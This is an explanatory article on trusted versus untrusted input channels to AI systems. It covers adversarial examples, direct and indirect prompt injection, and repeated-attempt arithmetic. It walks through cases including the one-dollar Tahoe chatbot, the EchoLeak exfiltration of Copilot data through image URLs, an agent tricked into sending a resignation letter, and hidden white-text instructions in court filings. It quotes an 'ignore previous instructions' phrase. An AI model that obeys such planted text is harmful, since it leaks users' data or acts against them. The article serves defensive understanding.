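# Trusted and untrusted input channels in the protection of AI systems

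## What makes an input channel trusted

An input channel is a route by which content reaches an AI system from outside, such as a chat box, a court's filing system, a roadside camera or a hospital's image archive. A channel is trusted when the system's operator assumes that no adversary has written or altered what comes through it, and untrusted when someone with an interest in misleading the system may be able to write to it.

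Trust in this sense is an assumption, and the operator can get it wrong. The macOS app for ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had a feature called Memories that kept a user's preferences for later conversations. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google and several universities, remarks that such a store would presumably count as a trusted source. But an attacker could use a web page or document that the app read to plant an instruction there, which made the app send all of the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

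### Known sender, unaltered content, honest sender

People who call a channel trusted often conflate three properties. Authentication establishes who sent an input. Integrity means nobody has altered the content since a given moment. Honesty means the sender has no interest in misleading the system.

Authentication, integrity and the honesty of the author can each hold without the other two. Suppose a car insurer uses a model to read repair estimates from garages. If a garage owner submits a padded estimate through the garage's own account and a clerk later changes a figure in the file, the insurer knows who sent it, but only authentication holds. If a fraudster's estimate arrives unaltered from an unknown address, only integrity holds. If an honest mechanic leaves an unsigned estimate on the counter and somebody adds a zero before it reaches the scanner, only the author's honesty holds,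 because the insurer can't tell who wrote the estimate and the figure has been changed.

Web browsers already handle the first two properties separately. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes how one mechanism controls which outside scripts a page may load and another confirms that a script has not changed since the page's developer approved it. The developer still has to judge whether the script's author meant well, because neither mechanism can check that. Agents are language models that can use tools to take actions, such as sending mail or opening web pages. Their position is worse because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, even the source of an instruction that reaches an agent is hard to assess.

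Because integrity means that data has not been altered "since a given moment", data that was misleading before that moment can still have integrity. Bo Li, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, made this point at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Security Risks of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2019). Her group stuck black and white rectangles on a stop sign, and an object detector labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign until the car was very close. She called the data "born" adversarial because the sign was altered before the camera took its picture. Nobody had tampered with the image file, so even perfect protection of the camera's files would only have preserved the misleading image.

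### Adversarial examples

The stickers on Li's sign are one form of adversarial example: an input that somebody has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gives a wrong answer. Researchers first reported the effect in neural networks in 2013. The lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, set the attack beside ordinary training, which is probably the easiest way to understand it. In training, an engineer holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the loss small, the loss being a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. An attacker does the reverse. He holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to make the loss large:

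maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here x is the original picture, y is its correct label, and δ is the change made to the picture. The budget ε limits how much any single pixel can change, so that the attacker cannot swap in a different picture.

A linear classifier shows why tiny changes to an image can be enough to alter a model's output. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1. If the sum for one photograph is −2, the usual logistic formula gives a 12% probability that it shows a cat. The attacker brightens each pixel with a positive weight by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, and darkens each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount.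 Each change raises the sum by only 0.0004, but all 10,000 together raise it by 3.9, which increases the probability of "cat" to 87%. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the sum by only about 0.04, because the changes would mostly cancel out.

Changing each pixel by ε can move a linear classifier's sum by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) derived this rule in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and tested it on handwritten digits. Their linear classifier, which told 3s from 7s, misclassified 1.6% of the clean images and 99% of the altered ones when ε was 0.25. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits. Because deep networks are not linear, they replaced the weight with the slope of the loss at each pixel, and one such network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong.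 Training a network of the same kind on altered images reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

Researchers still dispute whether adversarial examples are caused by many small pushes adding up. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues that they appear wherever the classifier's boundary runs close to the data, regardless of the number of pixels, and a survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), found no consensus. Goodfellow and colleagues also discuss how an input made to fool one model often fools others with different designs and training data. This probably matters more for the security of a channel than the cause does, because an attacker may not need a copy of the system he is attacking.

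### Prompt injection

The second attack, prompt injection, requires no calculation. It is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instruction. The injection is direct when the attacker types the text to the model, and indirect when the text is in content the model is given to read, such as an email or a web page.

The software that runs an AI agent can put trusted and untrusted text into the same model input. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in OpenClaw and similar agents, which run on a user's own machine and work across mail, files and calendars. The software first composes a system prompt from the agent's configured identity, its stored memories, the descriptions of its tools and the session history. It then adds the user's message and passes the whole list to the model. If the model's output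 calls for a tool, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the list and passes the list to the model again. A web page fetched by a tool therefore ends up in the same stream of text as the operator's rules. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined mixed trusted and untrusted data in this way. The agents also have a gateway that filters who may send them messages, but it doesn't check who wrote the web pages they fetch.

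Developers try to separate instructions from data with markers. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) gives a typical layout, in which one marker opens the instruction (write an efficient algorithm for the following problem) and another opens the data (calculate the Fibonacci sequence). An attacker who controls the data adds a sentence telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and share the code it generated for Bob. Although that sentence is correctly marked as data, nothing in the model's architecture enforces the distinction, so whether the model treats it as part of the problem or as an order depends on what it learned in training.

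Older computer systems enforce a separation between instructions and data. A processor with a no-execute bit will not run anything stored in a region of memory marked as data. A database that uses prepared statements receives the structure of a query separately from the values a user typed, so a typed value cannot become a command. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) calls this kind of separation a core security principle of modern computing and finds no formal equivalent in language models. *ASIDE* (2025) traces the gap to the first step of processing, where a standard model converts a word into the same string of numbers whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. The model has to infer the difference from context, and a marker is only one of several clues.

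The tag around a passage may not be the strongest clue a model uses to identify who is speaking. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) measured how models internally represent the speaker and found that a passage's style and its tag feed into the same internal features. When the two conflict, style dominates, so a model can treat text on a web page that sounds like a user's request as a user's request, whatever tag the developer has put around it. This helps explain why *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers delimiters and role labels useful engineering practice but not a hard boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further, conjecturing that persistent attackers will always get past separation that relies on the model itself, and it cites a long record of evaded defences. Newer designs try either to train the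 separation into the model or to enforce it from outside.

Agents sometimes need to follow instructions found in documents, so a flat ban, though simpler, would severely limit what they can do. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent opens the page, finds that the issue depends on a second one, and summarises both. The text it read has changed its task in a way that helps the user. They distinguish this from an attack by where the text came from and how far it changed the task.

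### What a real attacker can change

Both attacks raise the question of how robust a given model is. By 2018, many papers had addressed this question for image classifiers, mostly under the same rules. The attacker receives a random input, may change it by no more than ε, and wins if the model misclassifies it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) counted well over fifty papers that used these rules and asked which real attackers have to obey them. They could not find a convincing case in which the change had to be undetectable.

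This conclusion comes from examining what attackers of real systems are free to do. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to keep it watchable, but his viewers will tolerate cropping or a thick border, so he has no reason to keep the change small. A spammer writes a message from scratch. People banned from a building can wear any disguise that the guards won't find odd, and a thief with a stolen phone can hold anything in front of its face lock.

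The stop sign, the most common example in the defence papers, is a weak one. Working out a subtle pattern that fools a self-driving car takes skill, and the pattern may fail on the road. An attacker could instead knock the sign over, which always works and requires no skill or knowledge of machine learning. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, since signs blow down in the wind. Another proposed attack alters a cheque so that a bank's machine reads a larger sum. The bank would reverse the payment as soon as a teller compared it with the image, so an ordinary forgery might serve the criminal better.

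In a small test, Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the best defence then available for handwritten digits, which was built to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When they altered the background without limit but left the digit intact, the defence's robustness fell to 0%. They could also fool the model by drawing a line across the image at a random angle, which took a median of six attempts and no access to the model's internals. An attacker can even submit unaltered inputs until the model misclassifies one. Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed made this simple attack easier by increasing the error rate on ordinary inputs.

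Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this in the paper itself. In his view, the number of errors usually matters less for security than whether an attacker can easily find an error and repeat it, and a designer should trade ordinary accuracy against robustness according to how often attackers are present. In a comparison the paper reproduces, one defence was worth having only if attackers using the assumed method were present at least 7.1% of the time. But that calculation also requires specifying who the attackers are and what they do.

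The paper calls its scenarios sketches, and its failure to find a case in 2018 doesn't prove that none exists, but its main argument doesn't depend on there being none. A robustness figure holds only for attackers who stay within the limits the test assumed, so it means little until someone shows that real attackers face those limits. The same reasoning seems to apply to prompt injection. A low attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) on a fixed list of injected sentences is weak evidence of how well a system resists an attacker who can keep rewriting the sentence until it works.

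### Three questions for each channel

Gilmer and colleagues wanted every security claim to start from a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they can change and what they know. For a system already in use, much of the threat model consists of the answers to three questions about each channel.

Whether an input channel can be trusted depends partly on who can write to it, including people with no account or password. Anyone who can put a sticker on a sign can write to the channel of a camera that sees it, and anyone who runs a web page that an agent visits can write to the agent. A public chatbot takes text from anyone, while some police databases take entries only from officials.

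Whether a channel can be trusted also depends on what people could gain by attacking it. A channel may be wide open and still attract no serious attack. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures that people had posted on Twitter after fooling "Not Hotdog", a phone app that reports whether a photograph shows a hot dog. One picture showed a dachshund in a hot dog costume. The app was easy to fool, but nobody profited from fooling it. Even when an attacker could gain money or freedom, that gain has to be weighed against easier ways to get the same result, such as knocking over a stop sign instead of altering it to fool a self-driving car.

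Whether an input channel can be trusted depends partly on how its input is checked. The check may be a filter, a login, or a person who looks at the input before or after the model does. A driver who doctors his number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it may only guarantee that a human reviews the photograph. Gilmer and colleagues therefore expected him to prefer a clear spray that spoils the picture for people and machines alike. A check also protects only against problems in what it examines. A login verifies the sender but not the content. A clerk who reads a printed page will miss hidden text, such as white type on a white background, that software extracts from the file. A car insurer may know exactly which garage sent an estimate and that the file is unaltered, and still need somebody to inspect the car.

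## Public chatbots and assistants that read mail and web pages

In December 2023, the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, had a chat window labelled "powered by ChatGPT". Any visitor could use this input channel to type whatever they liked to the model, and some did so for hours.

### The one-dollar Tahoe

According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), Chris White, a software engineer who was thinking about buying a car, asked the dealership's chatbot to write a computer program, a task unrelated to cars, and it did. His screenshots spread, and other people tried the chatbot to see what else it would do. Chris Bakke told it to end every reply by declaring a legally binding offer, however ridiculous the question. He then offered $1 for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, which normally starts at $58,195 according to VentureBeat, and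 the chatbot accepted.

Colin Fraser asked for a smaller discount, which a busy dealer might have missed. The Decoder reported that he pretended to be a manager at the dealership and told the chatbot what deal to offer. The chatbot cut the price of a 2020 Trax from $18,633 to $17,300 and added a weekend at a resort. Both men used direct prompt injection, but Fraser also exploited the lack of authentication. When anyone can open a chat window, the model has no way to verify whether the person typing is really the manager.

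The dealership lost very little. Business Insider's reporter noted that the $1 offer was not legally binding, and nobody appears to have got a Tahoe through it. The chatbot could promise a car but apparently could not complete a sale, which still required a salesperson. It also gave out no confidential dealership data, according to Fullpath, the company that supplied it. The incident was somewhat embarrassing for the dealership, and Fullpath shut down the chatbot on its site.

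In a statement printed in The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot*, Fullpath said it had counted more than 3,000 attempts that weekend and thwarted every one. Bakke's screenshots make that hard to believe, unless Fullpath was counting only attempts to extract data. Its chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, made a weaker claim to Business Insider, that failed attempts far outnumbered successful ones. The reporter read some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot had often refused and kept to the subject of cars. A chatbot that refused nearly every time could still have produced Bakke's screenshots.

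A chatbot's mistaken offer can cost a dealer money even when nobody is attacking the chatbot. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) describes how Quinn, a chatbot used by a BMW dealership in Toronto, offered a customer $27,162.79 for his car, the amount he still owed on his loan. Quinn had apparently treated the loan balance as the purchase price. An employee caught the mistake and withdrew the offer, but the dealership honoured it after CBC News called, reportedly paying about $7,000 too much. The risk of bad publicity made it hard for the dealership to stand by the employee's correction. A dealer who could show that the customer had tricked the chatbot would presumably find it easier to refuse.

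### How a stranger's email reaches private files

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. Unlike the dealer's chatbot, it takes questions only from an organisation's own logged-in staff. But it reads their email to answer those questions, and anybody can send them an email, so the product still has a public input channel.

Greshake and co-authors demonstrated this kind of attack, indirect prompt injection, in 2023. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents fail, reports that the attack worked against several applications then in use. In one version, hidden text on a web page made a chatbot override its rules. The survey also describes a later test of 30 tool-using agents on 1,054 cases, in which roughly one attack in four succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4.

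The best-documented case against an office assistant is EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot that the security firm Aim Security found in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025) set out its threat model in *EchoLeak*. The attacker wants confidential files but has no account at the company and cannot query Copilot. He can only send content to an employee who occasionally uses Copilot at work.

The attack starts with an email that contains only ordinary-looking text, so the spam filter has no malware to find. When the employee later asks Copilot about a project, Copilot searches her mail and files and copies relevant passages into the model's input, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. These passages include text from the attacker's email. The model's input now contains both the email and the company's confidential documents, and the model can read whatever the employee can read. The model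 follows the email's instructions and puts confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's program automatically requests the image from that address, which sends the details to the attacker's server, while she sees at most a broken image.

Microsoft had placed several checks along this route, but each relied on something the attacker could control. A classifier looked for injected instructions but let through text that read like a request to a colleague. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but recognised only links written in the usual way. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch any other address on request. None of these checks kept text from outside the company separate from internal text. Reddy and Gujral argue that a strict separation could have blocked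 the attack.

Checking the sender's identity would have done little here. Attackers can write from their own genuine addresses, and most companies can't refuse mail from strangers, since some of them are customers.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published it in June as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously. The label "first real-world" exploit in Reddy and Gujral's title is therefore a little overstated. EchoLeak showed that data could be stolen through a product that thousands of businesses used, but no theft seems to have occurred. The programmer Simon Willison, who has followed these attacks for years, considered the method an extended variant of one already seen in a dozen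 products.

Willison (2025) attributes the danger to a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text an attacker may have written, and a way to send data out. The dealer's chatbot was exposed to such text but seems to have had little private data to leak. Copilot had all three, although its designers presumably never thought of loading an image as a way to send data.

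Agents that operate a web browser have even more ways to send data out, because sending data is part of what they are built to do. OpenAI launched one in October 2025 as part of its ChatGPT Atlas browser. Researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could steer it (Fortune, 2025). Brave, which makes a rival browser, warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable to such attacks. The agent may read emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forum posts and any page on the web, and strangers can put text in all of these.

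OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one of the company's own tests, in which an email planted in a test user's inbox contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, took it for an order, and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

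### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A public channel gives an attacker as many attempts as he has patience for. Suppose that one attempt succeeds with probability p, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

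1 − (1 − p)^k

If p = 1%, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts and about a 63% chance in 100. Reducing p to 0.1% lowers the chance for 100 attempts to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts raise it to 63% again. With 3,000 attempts, the number Fullpath counted in one weekend, the chance is 95% even at p = 0.1%.

Real attempts are not independent, however, and assuming that they are can cause a large error. In February 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen as an agent. VentureBeat reported that a single injection succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. If attempts were independent, the attacker's chance of at least one success would have passed 79% by the eighth attempt and been almost 100% by the 200th. The measured figure at the 200th attempt was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

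The attempts are probably not independent here, because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attacker can never fool an assistant on nine tasks out of ten, but each attempt on the tenth works 10% of the time. The average success rate is still 1%, but 100 attempts at a randomly chosen task now succeed at least once about 10% of the time instead of 63%, because on most tasks no attempt can work. Variation of this kind always makes the true figure lower than the one the formula gives for the average p. Repeating the same message has a similar effect, since a message that failed once will often fail again.

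An attacker who learns from his failures moves the figure the other way, because p rises as he keeps trying. OpenAI built such an attacker, an automated one, to test Atlas. It drafts an injection, tries it on a simulated copy of the agent, reads the agent's full record of reasoning and actions, and revises the draft several times before committing to it. OpenAI also trained it by reinforcement learning, so that it kept what had worked. An outsider would not see the agent's private reasoning, so he would learn more slowly, but he would still learn something. People also share what works. White's screenshots brought the crowd to the Watsonville chatbot, and anyone who read Bakke's post could copy his method.

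The operator of a public chatbot can slow a patient attacker by limiting messages. A limit of ten a day doesn't change p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but it spreads 100 attempts over ten days, which gives the operator time to notice. The limit works only if the operator can tell which messages come from the same person, and this is the main benefit of requiring accounts.

Bans can do more than limits. Suppose each attempt still has a 1% chance of success, but the operator notices 20% of failed attempts and bans the account each time. Each attempt then has a 0.99 × 20% = 19.8% chance of leading to a ban, so the attacker succeeds before he is banned with probability 1 / (1 + 19.8), or about 5%, however long he keeps trying. If he can open twenty accounts, his chance goes back to about 63%. The value of a ban therefore depends on what a new account costs, and on an anonymous chat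 window it may cost nothing. Fullpath added automatic bans after the weekend in Watsonville. These would deter a bored prankster more than someone with money at stake.

Rate limits and abuse monitoring do little against a stranger who sends an email, because he has no account with the assistant for the operator to ban. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* accordingly lists them as defences against people who prompt a model themselves. Against people who control what the model reads, it lists other measures, such as labelling where text came from and restricting what the model may do.

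The email attacker is at a disadvantage because he usually can't see how the assistant reacted to a failed attempt. He may be able to get around this by subscribing to the same product and practising on his own inbox, where his failures would leave no trace in the victim's logs. He can also send one email to a hundred employees, in which case k is the number of inboxes and he needs to get something from only one of them.

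### Measured success rates in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the company's latest flagship model on 3 September, contains some of the newest figures. It reports that the model withstood indirect prompt injection in 99.79% of queries, compared with 96.23% before. The attack success rate thus fell eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. If attempts were independent, an attacker making 100 of them would have succeeded at least once about 98% of the time at the old rate and about 19% at the new one.

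That is a large improvement, but the 0.21% is an average over individual queries, and OpenAI scores another kind of attack more strictly. In its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get harmful help out of a model, the attacker adjusts strategy over several turns and gets n attempts. The model passes only if it withstands all n. Such a score can't be better than the average over the same attempts, and it is closer to what the owner of an inbox wants to know.

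OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and then measured Astra's resistance with GPT-Red's evaluations. For one of the jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data, which better tests whether resistance carries over to unfamiliar attacks. Gilmer and colleagues' warning about image classifiers applies here too, so Astra's 0.21% may be optimistic for an inventive human attacker, though the figures don't show by how much.

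Attacks typed by the user now almost always fail in these tests. OpenAI puts Astra's resistance to them at 99.99%. For the previous generation, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the model Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. Two other models in the family, Terra and Luna, failed on 3.32% and 2.94% of indirect attacks. The direct and indirect tests use different attacks, so their failure rates are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that current models are more vulnerable to attacks in the text they fetch than to attacks typed by the user.

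Scores on older tests can make a system look safer than it is. OpenAI has dropped two of its earlier prompt injection tests, including one for assistants connected to outside services, because recent models score too well for the tests to show any difference between them. If a vendor quotes a near-perfect score on such a test in late 2026, customers learn very little about how well its system resists prompt injection.

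Anthropic has reported an attack success rate of 1% for an adaptive attacker who combined several known techniques. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes this as a meaningful risk and an unsolved problem. The 1% can't be ranked against Astra's 0.21% or the 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, since the three figures come from different attacks on different tasks. A percentage is also hard to use without the number of attempts, because the success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 alone ranges from 17.8% to 78.6% depending on how many the attacker makes.

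Outside tests would help show how far to trust the developers' own numbers, but fully independent ones are scarce. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is based on a large public competition in attacking agents indirectly, run by the security company Gray Swan AI. A competition suits a public channel because it invites many strangers to try attacks. However, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the study with people from the American and British governments' AI testing bodies, and Gray Swan also worked with OpenAI on the tests of Astra. The study therefore falls short of an outside audit, but it probably needed the companies' cooperation, and their involvement is not a reason to distrust it.

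### Whether anyone can fully fix it

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that prompt injection can be completely fixed. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, says it is "very possible" that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection in the way that engineers can eliminate SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. Engineers can prevent SQL injection completely with prepared statements, but language models have no equivalent because they only predict the next piece of text from the text so far.

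David C describes the model as a confused deputy, a computer security term for a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable", so its operator should plan for it to be fooled. The operator should assume that anyone who can write to the model's input can use all of its tools, and then consider how bad that would be. If the answer is intolerable, he suggests that the job may not be suitable for a language model.

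David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides an instruction in a CV telling the system to approve it. The same trick is a concern for court filings. Blocking known phrases won't stop the candidate, who can reword the instruction endlessly. But finding a wording that works may take several tries, so David C advises operators to record the model's failed attempts to use its tools, which may reveal an attacker who is still practising.

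He also fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection. It was known in the 1990s but peaked only around 2010, when most websites used databases and few of those sites were protected against it. Safer defaults became normal only after a decade of breaches. Developers are now building language models into most kinds of software, and this time they may have no complete fix to adopt.

OpenAI reached much the same conclusion two weeks later, in December 2025, when it wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to the scams that people fall for online. But it has more confidence in finding attacks early. The company has access to the internals of its own models and can use more computing power for the search than most attackers, so it hopes to discover new kinds of attack before they do and train the agent to resist them. It also asks users to limit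 the damage by keeping the agent logged out of sites it doesn't need, checking what it asks them to confirm, and giving it narrow tasks, because a broad request, such as to review all emails and take whatever action is needed, gives an attacker more ways to misdirect the agent.

The improvement from 3.77% to 0.21% came after both statements and is evidence that OpenAI's approach works better than a pessimist might have guessed. It doesn't refute either statement, because both concern a guarantee, not an average. David C's argument is limited to language models as they are now built. Researchers are trying to give models a built-in distinction between instructions and data, as in the work on ASIDE, and if they succeed, his central premise would no longer hold.

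The closest thing to open disagreement is between Microsoft and the National Cyber Security Centre, though the two may be talking about different things. PYMNTS describes Microsoft's system FIDES as able to prevent indirect prompt injection deterministically, meaning by fixed rules rather than the model's judgement. The Centre's David C doubts that a model can be made impossible to fool, but FIDES controls where information may flow in the system around the model, and he recommends safeguards of that sort himself.

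The dispute is then mostly about how much such safeguards reduce usefulness. David C passes on a simple rule from an online discussion between Willison and another programmer: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. If the rule were applied strictly, an assistant that had just read a stranger's email could do only what the stranger could do, so it couldn't open the user's files to draft a reply. The Record reported that the rule's proponent acknowledged it would "massively limit" what agents can do.

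## Court filings that carry hidden instructions

Courts know who files each document in a lawsuit, because the filer must sign it and certify that he is acting in good faith. A lawyer who breaks that promise can lose the right to practise. The filing system therefore authenticates senders, which the Watsonville chat window did not. But everyone who files a document has an interest in influencing whoever reads it.

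When only people read court filings, a filer had to persuade the court in words that the other side could read and answer. Some courts now use language models to summarise or sort filings, and software can read text in a file that no person sees on the page. In November 2025, Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, wondered in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* whether litigants would start to hide instructions in such text. Schlegel called this a thought exercise and hoped it would prove unnecessary. By August 2026, judges in Brazil and Connecticut had punished people for hiding instructions in filings.

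### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, was suing the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut's Superior Court, alleging privacy violations and discrimination. The chief clerk had refused his request for a default, a ruling against a party that fails to take a step the rules require. On 24 July 2026 he filed a new motion for default containing a hidden message that told any AI model reviewing the document to make its output agree with the filing and to work towards reversing the clerk's refusal. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that the message was in white, "tiny-point type", under the heading and again at the end. Another of his filings contained a shorter version.

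Judge Walter Spader found the hidden text because he read the filings on paper. According to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), he noticed odd stretches of white space in two of the printed filings and looked closer. Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings* adds that he denied the motion after reading a printed copy. Connecticut's courts don't use AI to review filings, so the instruction reached no model there.

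On 31 July Spader ordered Elliott to explain himself at a hearing and warned him about concealing text. Elliott still hid a line of nonsense in one filing and, on the morning of the hearing, added a hidden link to a comic video and the message "hi : ) i hope yo ucant see me". According to QLS Proctor's *Self-rep sanctioned for hiding AI prompts in pleadings* (2026), he told the judge that the later messages were a joke and that the original instructions were an audit of the court's AI systems.

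Some of the court's orders consisted of the single word "DENIED", and Elliott doubted that anyone was reading what he filed. He said this was why he wanted an audit, but Spader didn't believe him. In an email quoted in 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, Elliott argued that his instruction could have had only two outcomes. Either the court used no AI and nobody would ever discover the text, or an AI system would come across it and so confirm that it was reading the filings. In fact, the court used no AI and the judge discovered the text. The argument also leaves out the possibility that a model would obey the instruction and slant its summary. If Elliott had only wanted to find out whether an AI was reading his filings, he could have asked it for something harmless, such as an unusual word in its reply.

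The decision of 6 August compares the hidden text to an ex parte communication, a private contact between one side and the judge. Courts forbid these because the other side can't answer what it doesn't know about. Berman reprints long passages of the reasoning in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*. Spader wrote that Elliott could have addressed the court's possible use of AI in visible text, and he treated the choice to hide it as evidence of a malicious purpose. He said it didn't matter that the attempt had failed, and compared it to a concealed falsehood that the intended victim never reads.

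He had no specific rule to apply. In June 2026 Connecticut had begun requiring anyone who files a document to verify whatever an AI tool contributed to it, because lawyers had been submitting made-up citations generated by language models. Spader observed that a rule about a model's output doesn't cover someone who tampers with its input. He relied instead on the older duty of candour and on the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings.

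Under the sanction, Elliott may continue his case and may use AI to prepare his filings, but he has to bring them to the clerk's office in person, on paper. Spader called this "the narrowest measure that reliably addresses the conduct".

While writing the decision, Spader used Google's Gemini to translate a Brazilian ruling on the same kind of attack and Westlaw's AI features to check his authorities. A court that doesn't run AI on filings may therefore still give a model documents written by strangers. A ruling about prompt injection may also quote the hidden instruction, though nothing suggests that this affected the translation.

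404 Media uploaded Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling, and ChatGPT ruled against him. When the reporters asked whether the filing contained a prompt injection, ChatGPT said it had noticed and ignored one. This is a single trial, and a model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence of what influenced it. ChatGPT also seems to have mentioned the hidden text only when asked, so a judge who read just the draft ruling might never have learned of it. Techdirt mentions tests by lawyers in which some models caught such instructions and others did not.

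### What printing removes and scanning can bring back

A PDF file stores a page as drawing commands that set the position, size and colour of the characters. Programs that extract the text usually keep only the characters, so white words come out the same as black ones. A printer also follows the colour commands and puts down no ink for white characters on white paper, which leaves a gap like the ones Spader noticed. Anyone can check for hidden text on a screen by copying the whole page into a plain text editor and comparing the two, as the law firm Alston & Bird recommends for any document from outside.

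Scanning the paper creates a new file that starts as a picture. Optical character recognition (OCR) then finds letters by their shapes and stores them in a text layer, which Schlegel describes as sitting behind the page image. Because OCR works from the picture, it can't recover words that left no mark on the paper. Only software that reads the original file's own text picks up every character whatever its colour, although Harris Beach Murtha attributes this ability to OCR.

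Alston & Bird concludes that paper filing will prevent further injections, which it regards as an inherently digital tactic. Elliott disagrees, and he is probably right. He told 404 Media that light grey or similarly obscured text could survive on a paper filing that the court later scans. A reader may overlook pale grey words at the foot of a page, but the scanner can record them and the OCR program can convert them to ordinary text. A model would then read them like the rest of the filing.

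Very small type survives printing and scanning less reliably. A capital letter in 3-point type is about 0.7 mm tall, so a scan at 300 dots per inch records it about nine dots tall, which gives OCR little detail to work with. Scanning at 600 dots per inch doubles the number of dots. Printing and scanning also won't remove an instruction in normal black type on page 40 of an appendix, where a busy reader may never look.

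Requiring one person to file on paper works well enough as a sanction, because it makes hiding text harder and someone at the counter handles every page. A court that receives thousands of electronic filings a day can't go back to paper for all of them, so if it wants to use AI, it needs a way to find hidden text in the files.

### Brazil, where courts run AI on filings

Brazil's labour courts use an AI system called Galileu. In May 2026, some weeks before Elliott's motion, the Third Labour Court of Parauapebas, in the northern state of Pará, found an instruction in white type in a worker's initial petition. The law firm Jones Walker, which compares the incident with Elliott's on Mondaq, reports that Galileu flagged and blocked the passage before the model processed it. The court fined the two lawyers who filed the petition 10% of the amount in dispute, roughly R$84,000 or US$16,000. According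 to Estado de Minas' *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados*, the state bar also suspended them for 30 days.

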